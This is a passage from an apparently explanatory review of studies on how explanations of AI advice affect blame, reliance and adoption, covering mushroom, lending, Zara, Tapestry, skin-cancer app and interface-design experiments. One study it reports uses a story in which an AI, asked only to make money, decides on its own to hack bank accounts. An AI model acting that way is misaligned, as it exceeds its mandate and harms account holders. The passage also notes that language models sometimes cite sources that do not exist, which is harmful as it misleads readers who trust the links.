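In the first experiment, people who had seen explanations blamed the AI significantly less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Lima and colleagues had feared the opposite. The result only partly fits the prediction that explanations give users a chance to catch the error, because users should then also have blamed themselves more, and self-blame did not rise significantly.

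The second experiment did not replicate the result. None of the three explanations significantly changed how much participants blamed the AI or themselves. The largest difference was in self-blame among people who had seen similar images, and it was no longer significant once Leichtmann and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

The first result may still be real despite the failed replication. People blamed the AI slightly less with every type of explanation, and each confidence interval was wide enough to include an effect as large as the original one. Combining a heat map with similar images might also reduce blame more than either alone. But the hiring and hospital experiments, which compared explained and unexplained AI in roughly 770 people, also found no effect on how much people blamed the AI. This makes a general effect of that size less likely.

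Both mushroom experiments had a limitation that matters for the path model. Participants had seen explanations for other mushrooms, but they only imagined the poisonous one, without an explanation. They could not know whether they had missed a warning, such as a heat map showing that the app had relied on the wrong part of the picture. In the second experiment, people who thought they could have recognised the mistake did blame themselves more, as the model predicts, but the correlation was only 0.17.

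Leichtmann and colleagues found little sign of *scapegoating*, in which people blame the AI to feel less guilty themselves. In the second experiment, people blamed themselves (4.7) and the AI (4.6) about equally, and blamed the developers (4.3) and the friend (3.7) less. Many comments referred to what someone should or could have done. One participant wrote that they could have asked an expert, and another thought the friend should have checked what he was eating. Others blamed everyone who had contributed, without mentioning what anyone should or could have done.

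### Feeling less responsible and checking less

Responsibility might also affect decisions before anything goes wrong. People who expect to answer for a decision tend to think about it more carefully. If an explanation makes users feel that the AI is responsible for the outcome, they may make less effort to check its advice.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied this with 200 people who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. After a first judgement, participants saw the AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw SHAP scores. The AI was 98% accurate on ordinary data, but the researchers altered some of the inputs so that it would be wrong on half the cars in the experiment. Participants got no feedback during the experiment on their own accuracy or the AI's.

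The participants then filled in a questionnaire about how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible they thought it was for the result. Matschak and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how these perceptions were related to each other and to "negative consultations", in which someone abandons a correct judgement for the AI's wrong answer.

| Link in the model | Standardised coefficient |
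|---|---|
| Seeing explanations → perceived transparency | 0.19 |
| Perceived transparency → trust in the AI's competence | 0.80 |
| Perceived transparency → responsibility placed on the AI | 0.66 |
| Trust → wrongly abandoned judgements | 0.27 |
| Responsibility placed on the AI → wrongly abandoned judgements | 0.33 |
| Perceived transparency → wrongly abandoned judgements, directly | −0.26 |

A coefficient of 0.66 means that people one standard deviation higher in perceived transparency placed about two-thirds of a standard deviation more responsibility on the AI. In the model, perceived transparency directly helped people resist wrong advice, but it also led them to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more errors. These indirect effects add up to 0.43, and subtracting the direct benefit leaves a net increase in errors of 0.17. Matschak and colleagues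 conclude that explanations can encourage people to hand over responsibility and stop checking.

However, only the explanations were randomly assigned. Transparency, trust and responsibility were the participants' own impressions, so the strong links between them could have other causes. Someone who likes AI in general may find it clear, competent and responsible for good work, with or without an explanation.

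The correlations are much weaker in the comparison that randomisation does support, between people who saw explanations and people who didn't. Seeing explanations correlated at 0.10 with responsibility placed on the AI and at 0.105 with wrongly abandoned judgements. Neither is statistically significant, since with 200 people a correlation has to reach about 0.14. The correlation with abandoned judgements amounts to roughly 0.3 more errors per person over 12 cars. The data are compatible with explanations having either a small harmful effect or none.

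The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because participants answered the questionnaire after making their decisions. One item was "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation". Someone who had switched to the AI's answer on several cars would have good reason to agree, and would also have had more chances to switch wrongly. Following the AI may therefore have led people to hold it responsible, rather than the reverse.

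The questions were also about causing a result and deserving credit for it, such as whether the AI should get credit for most of what had been accomplished. The participants did not know that the AI had made mistakes, so they had no failure to blame it for. The study therefore provides little evidence about blame after harm, and none about who must account for the result.

### Responsibility when the AI explains nothing

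*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examines how people assign responsibility without explanations, which provides a baseline for judging what explanations change. It reports four experiments with 1,801 people about a two-member team that processed bank loans. The team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, and nothing indicated which member was at fault. The second member was either a human colleague or an AI. Participants rated the first member's responsibility from 0 to 100.

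| Whose responsibility people judged | Paired with a colleague | Paired with an AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, discrimination (first experiment) | 40.8 | 47.8 | +7.0 |
| Another employee's, falsified records | 51.4 | 64.6 | +13.2 |
| Another employee's, filing error | 53.8 | 65.0 | +11.1 |
| Their own, irresponsible lending | 48.5 | 58.9 | +10.4 |
| Their own, discrimination (fourth experiment) | 45.3 | 55.6 | +10.3 |
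| Another employee's, discrimination | 55.1 | 64.1 | +9.0 |

In every comparison, people held the human more responsible when the other member was an AI, even when they were judging themselves and could have blamed the AI. The paper's summary gives a difference of 14.2 for the falsified records, but its detailed analysis is consistent with 13.2.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People thought the AI had less freedom to act independently than a human colleague, so they expected the human to question or overrule it. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy accounted statistically for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI raised human responsibility. How much of a mind the AI seemed to have did not account for the effect. The researchers measured perceived autonomy without manipulating it and did not preregister the experiments, so the mechanism is less certain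 than the effect.

None of these experiments included explanations. An explanation might reduce the responsibility people assign to the human if it made the AI seem more autonomous, or increase it if it gave the human more to check. Nyilasy and colleagues list explainability among the features that future studies should vary.

In *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025), 321 participants judged the outcomes of decisions that a person and an AI had made together. Overall, they were more likely to give the AI the greater responsibility. This need not contradict the lending experiments, which compared a human working with an AI to a human working with a colleague. A person can get more responsibility in that comparison while the AI still gets the larger share. In the first lending experiment, people paired with an AI rated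 their own responsibility at 47.8, just below the midpoint.

Blame also depends on who chose the harmful action. When the user in Carro and Lagnado's story asked the AI only to make money, and the AI decided to hack bank accounts, participants rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. When the user ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user more than the AI. An agent that acts alone may attract more of the blame than an AI that recommends a loan decision to an officer, which is closer to a supervised tool. When the story also included the developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but they did not see the AI as less of a cause.

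### Judging yourself and judging others

An explanation could change how responsible a user feels without changing how responsible an observer thinks they are, or the reverse. The user's feeling may affect how carefully they check the next answer, and the observer's judgment may decide whether the user keeps their job or has to pay compensation.

The fourth lending experiment compared how responsible participants held themselves with how responsible they held an employee called Jo in the same situation. When the team included an AI, participants rated their own responsibility at 55.6 and Jo's at 64.1. With a human colleague instead, the ratings were 45.3 and 55.1. Participants rated themselves eight to ten points lower than Jo, but working with an AI raised both ratings by about the same amount.

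The experiments on explanations tested only some kinds of responsibility judgement. In the mushroom experiments, people judged themselves after an imagined accident. The people who priced cars judged their own real decisions without knowing the outcomes. In the hiring and hospital stories, observers judged an organisation that had left the decision to an AI. Schoenherr and Thomson (2024), in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, also studied observers, asking students to assign responsibility for automation failures much as an auditor might.

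None of these studies had observers judge a professional who had read an explanation and followed bad advice anyway, although a bank or a hospital would face that situation after a serious mistake. Suppose an officer approves a loan, the borrower defaults, and an auditor finds that the AI's explanation gave a high income as the main reason, although the payslips in the file showed a much lower one. On the path model, the explanation counts as evidence against the officer, who had an obligation to check and, apparently, the capacity to do so.

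The auditor may overestimate that capacity. The auditor knows the loan went bad and searches one explanation for a warning. The officer may have seen hundreds of explanations, most of them for sound recommendations, and had only a few minutes for each. The warning may have taken too much effort to find, as with the written paths in the maze experiments.

Researchers use the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator bears too much of the responsibility for a system's failure. Explanations could shift even more responsibility onto the operator if organisations treat having shown one as proof that the user could have caught the mistake. Whether the user could have caught it depends on what they could check at the time, how long checking would have taken, and whether they had the authority to overrule the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues advise organisations to decide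 who can override a recommendation and to record how each decision was made, so that the responsibility people assign matches the control the employee had.

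## Do explanations lead people and organisations to adopt AI?

Many companies expect explanations to increase adoption of AI, because they believe people avoid systems they don't understand. Experiments with patients partly support this belief, since a short account of how an algorithm works made patients more willing to try it. Evidence from workplaces is mixed. Managers at one fashion company followed an AI's advice more often once they could interpret their own results, but staff at another preferred the advice of a model they couldn't interpret.

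### Why product teams want explanations

Product teams often worry that users will trust their AI too little, and they hope explanations will increase adoption. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) found this in interviews with 20 designers and user-experience specialists who worked on AI products at IBM.

The designers also described what users gain from explanations. Before committing to a system, a customer may want to know what data it learned from and whether its logic fits what experts in the field know. Later, an explanation can help users decide what to do. If a supply-chain tool predicts a late delivery, the user can do nothing if the cause is a storm, but might be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call.

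Some designers had seen explanations put users off, because an explanation could expose reasoning that users considered wrong, over-simplified or outdated. One designer spoke of a product becoming a "victim of trying to be too transparent". Doctors told another team that they cared most about not having their workflow interrupted. About two-thirds of the products gave some description of the data or the algorithm, but only 37.5% explained individual decisions.

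These interviews show what designers at one company believed. They don't show whether explanations made anyone buy a product or keep using it.

### Using an AI without following it

Someone may be happy to use an AI and still reject its output. Woodcock and colleagues showed 750 healthy people a video of a symptom checker that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rarer disease in which arteries near the temples become inflamed. Each diagnosis came with one of three types of explanation, such as a counterfactual, or no explanation.

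Afterwards, 91.5% of participants said they would consider using this kind of app. But Woodcock and colleagues report that only 57% of those who saw the migraine diagnosis, and 71% of those who saw the other diagnosis, agreed that the patient should follow the app's advice. A company that counted only downloads would not learn whether users think the advice should be followed.

The type of explanation did not significantly affect trust for either disease, though the result for temporal arteritis was closer to significance (*p* = 0.09). Woodcock and colleagues conclude that explanations matter more when people know little about a disease, but these results are weak evidence for that conclusion. The participants were also judging advice given to somebody else, and might act differently if they were ill themselves.

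### The illusion of understanding doctors

People may be wary of medical AI partly because they overestimate how well they understand doctors. The *illusion of explanatory depth* is people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do. It weakens when they try to explain the thing, for example by describing what happens inside the slider of a zip. According to *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI pharmacy intravenous*, researchers have mostly documented the illusion with mechanical devices and natural phenomena.

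Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, studied medical AI in five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes one of them. Participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer, and rated how well they understood the process. They then wrote an explanation of it and rated their understanding again.

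On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating for the dermatologist fell from 5.08 to 4.52 after people had tried to explain what a dermatologist does. The rating for the algorithm fell from 3.99 to 3.83, which was not a significant change. People already knew they didn't understand the algorithm, but had not realised how little they knew about the doctor's methods.

In two further experiments, some participants saw a simple diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm assessed a mole. One diagram used four features that can indicate skin cancer: asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Another showed an algorithm comparing a photograph with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles. Participants then rated how likely they were to use the service.

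| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Doctor, no diagram | Algorithm, no diagram | Doctor, diagram | Algorithm, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, one experiment | 5.31 | 4.20 | 5.79 | 5.71 |
| Willingness to use, same experiment | 5.18 | 4.61 | 5.32 | 5.31 |
| Understanding, other experiment | 5.20 | 4.50 | 6.15 | 5.92 |
| Willingness to use, same experiment | 5.73 | 4.66 | 6.07 | 5.49 |

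The diagrams made people more willing to use the algorithm without making them less willing to see a doctor. The preference for the doctor disappeared in one experiment and fell by about half in the other. In the second case, people felt they understood the algorithm almost as well as they understood the doctor, so they must also have had other reasons for preferring the doctor.

To test the effect outside a survey, the researchers ran Google search advertisements for SkinVision, an app that assesses photographs of moles. One version said the algorithm checked whether moles were cancerous, while the other said it checked how similar they were to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. The advertisements appeared 14,013 times over five days. People clicked on the plain version 3.29% of the time and on the version with the explanation 6.36%.

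The explanation added about 31 clicks for every 1,000 appearances, a large effect for a few extra words. But a click only took people to the app's Google app store page, so the test doesn't show how many installed the app or were still using it a month later. The words "shape", "size" and "colour" may also have attracted people by matching what they had searched for, whether or not they felt they understood the algorithm better.

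Unlike most explanations in earlier experiments, these describe how an algorithm works in general, and people see them before it has given any answer. They could affect whether someone tries the app, but they don't help that person judge whether its answer about a particular mole is right.

### Price recommendations at Zara

Employees often have no say in whether their company adopts an AI system, but they can ignore its advice. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) mention a consumer electronics company where, a year after new inventory software was introduced, staff were overriding it more than 80% of the time.

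Their own study covered seven clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara between 2010 and 2013. Every week, Zara's software forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot, the software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' pay depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations without being told to.

Zara's managers often rejected the prices that its software recommended. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers had to use the software but could overrule it, and in the winter sale of 2010 they accepted 61.0% of its prices. Franchise managers, who were free to set prices without it, accepted only 46.4%. Managers had long tried to sell all their stock before the sale ended, and they kept doing so, although a company can sometimes earn more by keeping prices higher and leaving some goods unsold. The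 software's median recommended price cut in a given week was zero, while the median cut managers chose was about 20%.

Zara made two changes to the screen. In summer 2011, it began to show managers a revenue score, their clearance revenue as a percentage of what the stock would have earned at full price. This had no significant effect. In summer 2012, it added each manager's own score from the same week of the previous year, which gave managers a way to interpret the current score. For example, a manager whose score had dropped from 60 to 55 could see that sales were going worse than a year earlier. After this change, franchise managers' acceptance of the recommended prices rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores.

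The effect varied with how often franchise managers had followed the software before:

| Franchise managers, by earlier acceptance of the prices | Change after Zara added last year's score |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +15.3 points |
| Second quarter | +5.5 points |
| Third quarter | No clear change |
| Highest quarter | −4.7 points |

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that the change helped most with the managers who had resisted most. However, some of this pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Acceptance in the highest quarter also fell after the first change, by 16 points, although that change had no overall effect. But regression to the mean can't explain why the average rose.

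The average is also uncertain, because Zara introduced each change for everyone at once. The researchers so had to assume that franchise managers would otherwise have followed the same trend as managers of Zara's own stores. They allowed for experience with the software, but franchise managers started from a lower level and might have caught up anyway.

The new screen helped managers interpret their own results and directed their attention to revenue rather than stock. It did not explain the AI's recommendations. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) advises companies to make the logic behind recommendations clear. That may be sensible, but Zara did not test it.

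Staff can also misread the outcomes they see. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes staff who, after a product had sold out, ordered less of it than an automated system proposed, which hurt performance. The paper attributes the smaller orders to censorship bias. Sales figures leave out the customers who found an empty shelf, so demand looks lower than it was.

### Staff who preferred the model they couldn't interpret

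DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) tested interpretability more directly in a field experiment at a large fashion company, reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Tapestry's employees decided how many of each product to send to each store.

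For half of the decisions, employees received recommendations from a simple model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data and information such as promotions and holidays. The two models performed about equally well, but when employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the machine-learning model, which they couldn't interpret. They also made better decisions with it.

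To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. They found a habit they call *overconfident troubleshooting*. When the simple model made a surprising recommendation, employees looked for the reason, made up a story about what had gone wrong, and overruled the recommendation. For example, someone might see that a store was due to receive 40 handbags because of three weeks of strong sales, decide that a local festival had caused them, and send only 20. With the complex model, employees had no visible reasoning to dispute.

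On the fault-revealing account, explanations are supposed to help people notice such things, and sometimes the festival really would be the reason. But at Tapestry, overruling the simple model led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue. Seeing how the model worked did not enable employees to tell when it was wrong.

The researchers' other explanation is *social proof*, or looking to what other people do when unsure. Employees were reassured because they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the complex model.

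That makes it hard to say how much interpretability mattered. The models also used different data, and an employee might reasonably have more confidence in one that accounted for promotions and holidays. A cleaner test would give two groups the same recommendations from the same model and show only one group how it worked, with colleagues equally involved in both cases.

The results are still compatible with those of Cadario and colleagues, because people in both studies may have felt they understood an algorithm better than they did. This feeling removed a reason for patients to avoid the algorithm, while employees who already did the job themselves felt entitled to correct it.

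The kind of explanation may also matter. In the MIT Solve experiment, written rationales made screeners follow GPT-4's recommendations more often. A rationale gives reasons for one answer, whereas a simple model shows the rule behind all its answers and which cases that rule ignores.

### Other tests of whether explanations increase use

Interpretability may also make little difference either way. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) tested the common belief that people are slow to adopt AI because they can't interpret it. Participants made predictions, saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI, which they call the weight of advice:

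weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) ÷ (AI's prediction − first prediction)

A person who starts at 25%, sees the AI predict 50% and settles on 40% has a weight of advice of 0.6, because they moved 60% of the way to the AI's prediction. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust* gives the example of someone who moves from 25% to 75% after the AI predicts 50%, which is a weight of 2 and a clear case of trusting the AI too much. Interpretability had no significant effect on trust in this experiment. This fits the weak link between explainability and trust in pooled studies, although the weight of advice measures reliance, not adoption.

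Promising patients an explanation did not make them more likely to choose an AI diagnosis either. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, patients read about a clinic that offered a diagnosis by a human specialist or by an AI. Some also read that their own doctor would explain the AI's advice and take it into account in the final decision, which had no such effect. Patients were more likely to choose the AI if they were told it was more accurate or if the doctor encouraged them to use it, though many still refused.

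Patients may care more about who makes the decision than about whether anyone explains it. *More AI, Less Care-Seeking*, a national survey experiment in China published in 2026, varied how much a family doctor service relied on AI. People's intention to seek care stayed fairly stable while the AI had a small role, but fell sharply once it became the main decision-maker. Describing the AI as a specialised medical model made the drop smaller. The experiment measured stated intentions, and patients with few other options might use the service anyway.

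### What a company gives up for a rule it can explain

Companies may also hesitate to adopt explainable systems because they expect simpler models to earn less. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) estimated this loss for a retailer choosing which customers would get a discount.

Zhang required the whole policy to be one sentence that an employee could say to a customer. The sentence had to be the actual rule, not a summary of a more complex model. For example, the rule could be to send the offer to anyone who lives in Chicago and hasn't bought anything for 30 days.

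The data came from an experiment on 176,961 households, in which a retailer mailed a $10 discount to a random selection of them in December 2003. Because the mailing was random, Zhang could estimate the profit that different policies would have made. The best rule with three conditions selected people who had spent a lot at Christmas but not in spring, along with people who had spent relatively little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

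This rule would have earned 23 cents less per customer than the best complex model, a loss of 7.5%, but 38 cents more than sending the discount to everyone. The complex model's advantage over sending it to everyone was therefore 61 cents per customer, and the one-sentence rule kept about 62% of that. The loss looks smaller as a share of total profit than as a share of the gain from targeting.

Zhang also found that a company gets a more profitable simple rule by deriving it directly from the data than by training a complex model first and then simplifying it.

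For a company with 10 million customers, 23 cents each comes to $2.3 million a month. Zhang compares this with a $20 million fine that regulators impose 10% of the time, an expected cost of $2 million, and concludes that some companies might prefer to risk the fine.

But EU law probably requires much less than Zhang's rule provides. A $10 discount would rarely be serious enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Even for a credit decision, a counterfactual explanation might satisfy the EU Court of Justice, and a company could provide one without abandoning its complex model.

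The estimate comes from one promotion more than 20 years ago, so the cost could be very different in lending or medicine. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from customers who like knowing the rule and any loss from customers who learn to exploit it.

### Is more adoption a good thing?

One objection to all this research is that getting more people to use an AI does good only if the AI is better than what they would use otherwise. In the advertising test, for example, the longer advertisement nearly doubled the share of people who clicked, but it contained no information about how often SkinVision was right.

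*Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman and colleagues, 2020) found only nine studies of the apps' accuracy, all small and of poor quality. In these studies, clinicians rather than ordinary users chose the moles and took the photographs.

A later test of SkinVision was discouraging. In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, Jahn, Navarini and colleagues (2022) tested the app on 1,204 moles and similar marks on 114 high-risk patients in Basel. The app classified 224 of them as high-risk, while dermatologists considered only nine suspicious. Laboratory tests on 61 of the marks found six melanomas. The app and the dermatologists each caught five of these, but the app also flagged 22 of the 55 marks that were not melanoma, while the dermatologists flagged four.

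Six melanomas are too few to show which was better at catching cancer, and the app may have improved since 2021. But for patients like these, a description that persuaded more people to use the 2021 version would have led to more false alarms and perhaps more unnecessary surgery.

Explanations can also make a bad system more acceptable to the people it affects. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) reports a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments on how customers react to algorithmic decisions. Customers could be more satisfied when they learned the goal of a decision, and they considered such explanations fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means.

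Refusing a good system also does harm. If an AI diagnoses a disease more accurately than the available specialists, patients who insist on a specialist will sometimes get the wrong treatment, or get the right one too late. Doctors can cause similar harm by ignoring correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested an AI that helps doctors examine patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Doctors made more correct decisions with the AI's help, but they disregarded its correct advice in nearly 16% of cases. Of the decisions they changed after seeing correct advice, 9% went from right to wrong.

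Both harms are real, and comparing an algorithm with current practice can show which is more likely, while a description of how it works can't. Zara found in a pilot that the software raised revenue before it tried to get more managers to follow it. A clinic could compare a skin-cancer app with its own dermatologists, on its own patients, before encouraging anyone to download it.

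## What kinds of interface help people rely on AI only when it is right?

The most promising designs give readers something to compare an AI's answer with, such as evidence for other answers or links to sources. In single experiments, each has helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Designs that slow readers down or warn them have a mixed record, and some only make people follow the AI's advice less often, whether or not it is right. Nearly all the evidence comes from short online studies.

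### One recommendation on eight different screens

Suppose a funder uses a language model to screen grant proposals, as in the MIT Solve experiment. A charity asks for $80,000 to send parents text messages about their children's vaccinations. The screener sees this invented recommendation:

> Reject. The team has never run a health project. Its malaria testing programme reached 2,000 people, but the proposal does not show that the team could manage a project of this size. The budget is too high, and the idea is not original.

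The statement about the team's experience is false, because page 6 of the application describes malaria testing, which is a health project. A busy screener could easily miss the error because the text reads well. Each design below changes what the screener sees and has to do.

| Design | What changes on the screen | What the screener has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | The recommendation stays hidden until the screener enters a verdict | Read the application and commit to a judgement |
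| Wait | The recommendation appears after 30 seconds | Nothing, though they may start thinking about the application |
| Evidence for and against | Two lists replace the verdict, with the malaria programme under "fund" and the budget under "reject" | Weigh the two sides |
| Sources | The claim about experience links to page 6 of the application | Open the page and compare |
| Marked contradiction | The two statements about the team's past work appear in the same colour | Decide which one is true |
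| Disclaimer | A line under the text asks the screener to verify it | Choose what to check, and find a way to check it |
| Uncertainty highlighting | Words the model was unsure about appear in red | Decide whether the doubt matters |
| Implicit answer | The reasons stay, but the word "Reject" disappears | Work out which verdict the reasons support |

The screener can use the link to page 6 to correct the false statement in seconds. Highlighting might miss it, because a language model can assign high confidence to a false sentence.

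### Deciding first, or waiting

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*).

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an influential early test on AI advice, researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient, so people could catch the mistake by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph.

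Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to click a button to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw the suggestion straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the other three conditions. Those three conditions worked about equally well.

Overall, though, the two groups picked the right ingredient about equally often (56% and 57%). These averages imply that forcing also made people less likely to follow good advice. When the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion straight away and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing therefore raised discernment from roughly 8 points to 19. These estimates are rough because the published averages are statistically adjusted.

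When the AI was wrong about a meal, both groups did worse than people who had no AI. People without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of these meals, compared with 27% for people who used the forcing designs and 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, but did not like them significantly less.

A fall in overreliance is not enough to show that a design works. Suppose a new screen cuts the share of wrong answers that people follow from 60% to 45%, but also cuts the share of right answers they follow from 80% to 65%. Overreliance has dropped by 15 points, but discernment, the gap between the two shares, is still 20 points. People have become more cautious without getting better at judging the answers. If they had still followed 80% of the right answers, discernment would have risen to 35 points.

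Later experiments tried other kinds of forcing. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, one with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people who corrected spelling and grammar. People who saw only part of the AI's explanation and had to fill in the rest relied less on its wrong suggestions.

The kind of thinking a design requires may also matter. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with deliberate errors in three of them. Before judging a draft, one group identified the assumptions behind each step of the plan, a second considered how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

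People who examined assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the "what if" questions, but participants found the "what if" questions more helpful. In the direct comparisons, neither group differed significantly from the control group, although the paper's summary describes the difference between the two groups as a reduction in overreliance.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, seems to contradict the first. In it, people who examined assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly. But it also shows people judging flawed drafts better than sound ones, while the raw figures show the opposite, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong judgments. If so, the second analysis supports the questions about assumptions.

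### Evidence for several answers

Cognitive forcing changes when people see the AI's argument for its answer, but they still see an argument for only one answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argues that this is the wrong kind of help, because a decision-maker also needs information about the other options. He proposes *evaluative AI*, which presents evidence for and against each option and makes no recommendation.

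*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared three interfaces with 302 people, who used an AI model to help judge whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's answer and an explanation. A second saw only the explanation. The third saw how each feature of the house, such as its age or location, counted for or against each of the three price ranges.

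| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 points |
| Explanation only | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.5 points |
| Evidence for and against every price | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 points |

Hiding the answer reduced overreliance by about 20 points, but it reduced agreement with right answers even more. People became more cautious overall and slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Giving people evidence about all three prices reduced overreliance just as much, and they kept most of the benefit of the right answers. All three groups took about 18 minutes.

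A follow-up with 95 people suggests why. People who saw only the explanation often ignored it, perhaps because they could not tell which price it supported. People who saw evidence on every price used it more, and they noticed when two prices had equally good support. But the evidence could still mislead them. For one expensive house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium.

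But another experiment, reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found that evidence for and against the options did not significantly improve decisions, and that people engaged with it only to a limited extent. Bansal and colleagues' earlier attempt to present the case for a second answer did not make people significantly more accurate either. Evaluative AI has therefore clearly helped in only one experiment, on one set of houses, and needs more tests.

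In the grant example, two lists would clearly show the malaria programme as a reason to fund the charity. They would help less if the model had overlooked the programme, since it would then appear in neither list.

### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source lets readers check a claim if they open it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links with 308 people. Participants used a fictional language model called Theta to help answer difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

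| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones, and discernment could fall below zero. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources alone made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

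Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the AI is right. Adding one raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the explanation would be worth adding for an AI that is right more than about 57% of the time. But the gain would come from people following the AI more often, and they would be slightly worse at telling when it is right.

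Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and only 45 opened one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but did not open them. This comparison is not randomised, so part of the gap may reflect who chose to click. Some participants said that the links made an answer more credible, which is a risk if people don't open them.

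The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that language models sometimes cite pages that do not exist or do not support their claims. Links like those could make matters worse.

When there was no explanation, checking sources added about 11 seconds to a question if Theta was right and 30 seconds if it was wrong, perhaps because people had to resolve a conflict. People were also more satisfied with explanations than with sources. For wrong answers, they rated the justification 5.5 on a seven-point scale when they saw only an explanation and 3.9 when they saw only sources.

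Explanations can also contain contradictions that reveal a mistake. Theta's answer to the Brazil question was yes, but its explanation gave Brazil 213 million of South America's 430 million people, which is about half. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such a contradiction. People agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

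Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. The finding also depends on the contradictions being easy to notice. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions for the reader, as on the redesigned grant screen, but they did not test this.

### Warnings and highlighted doubts

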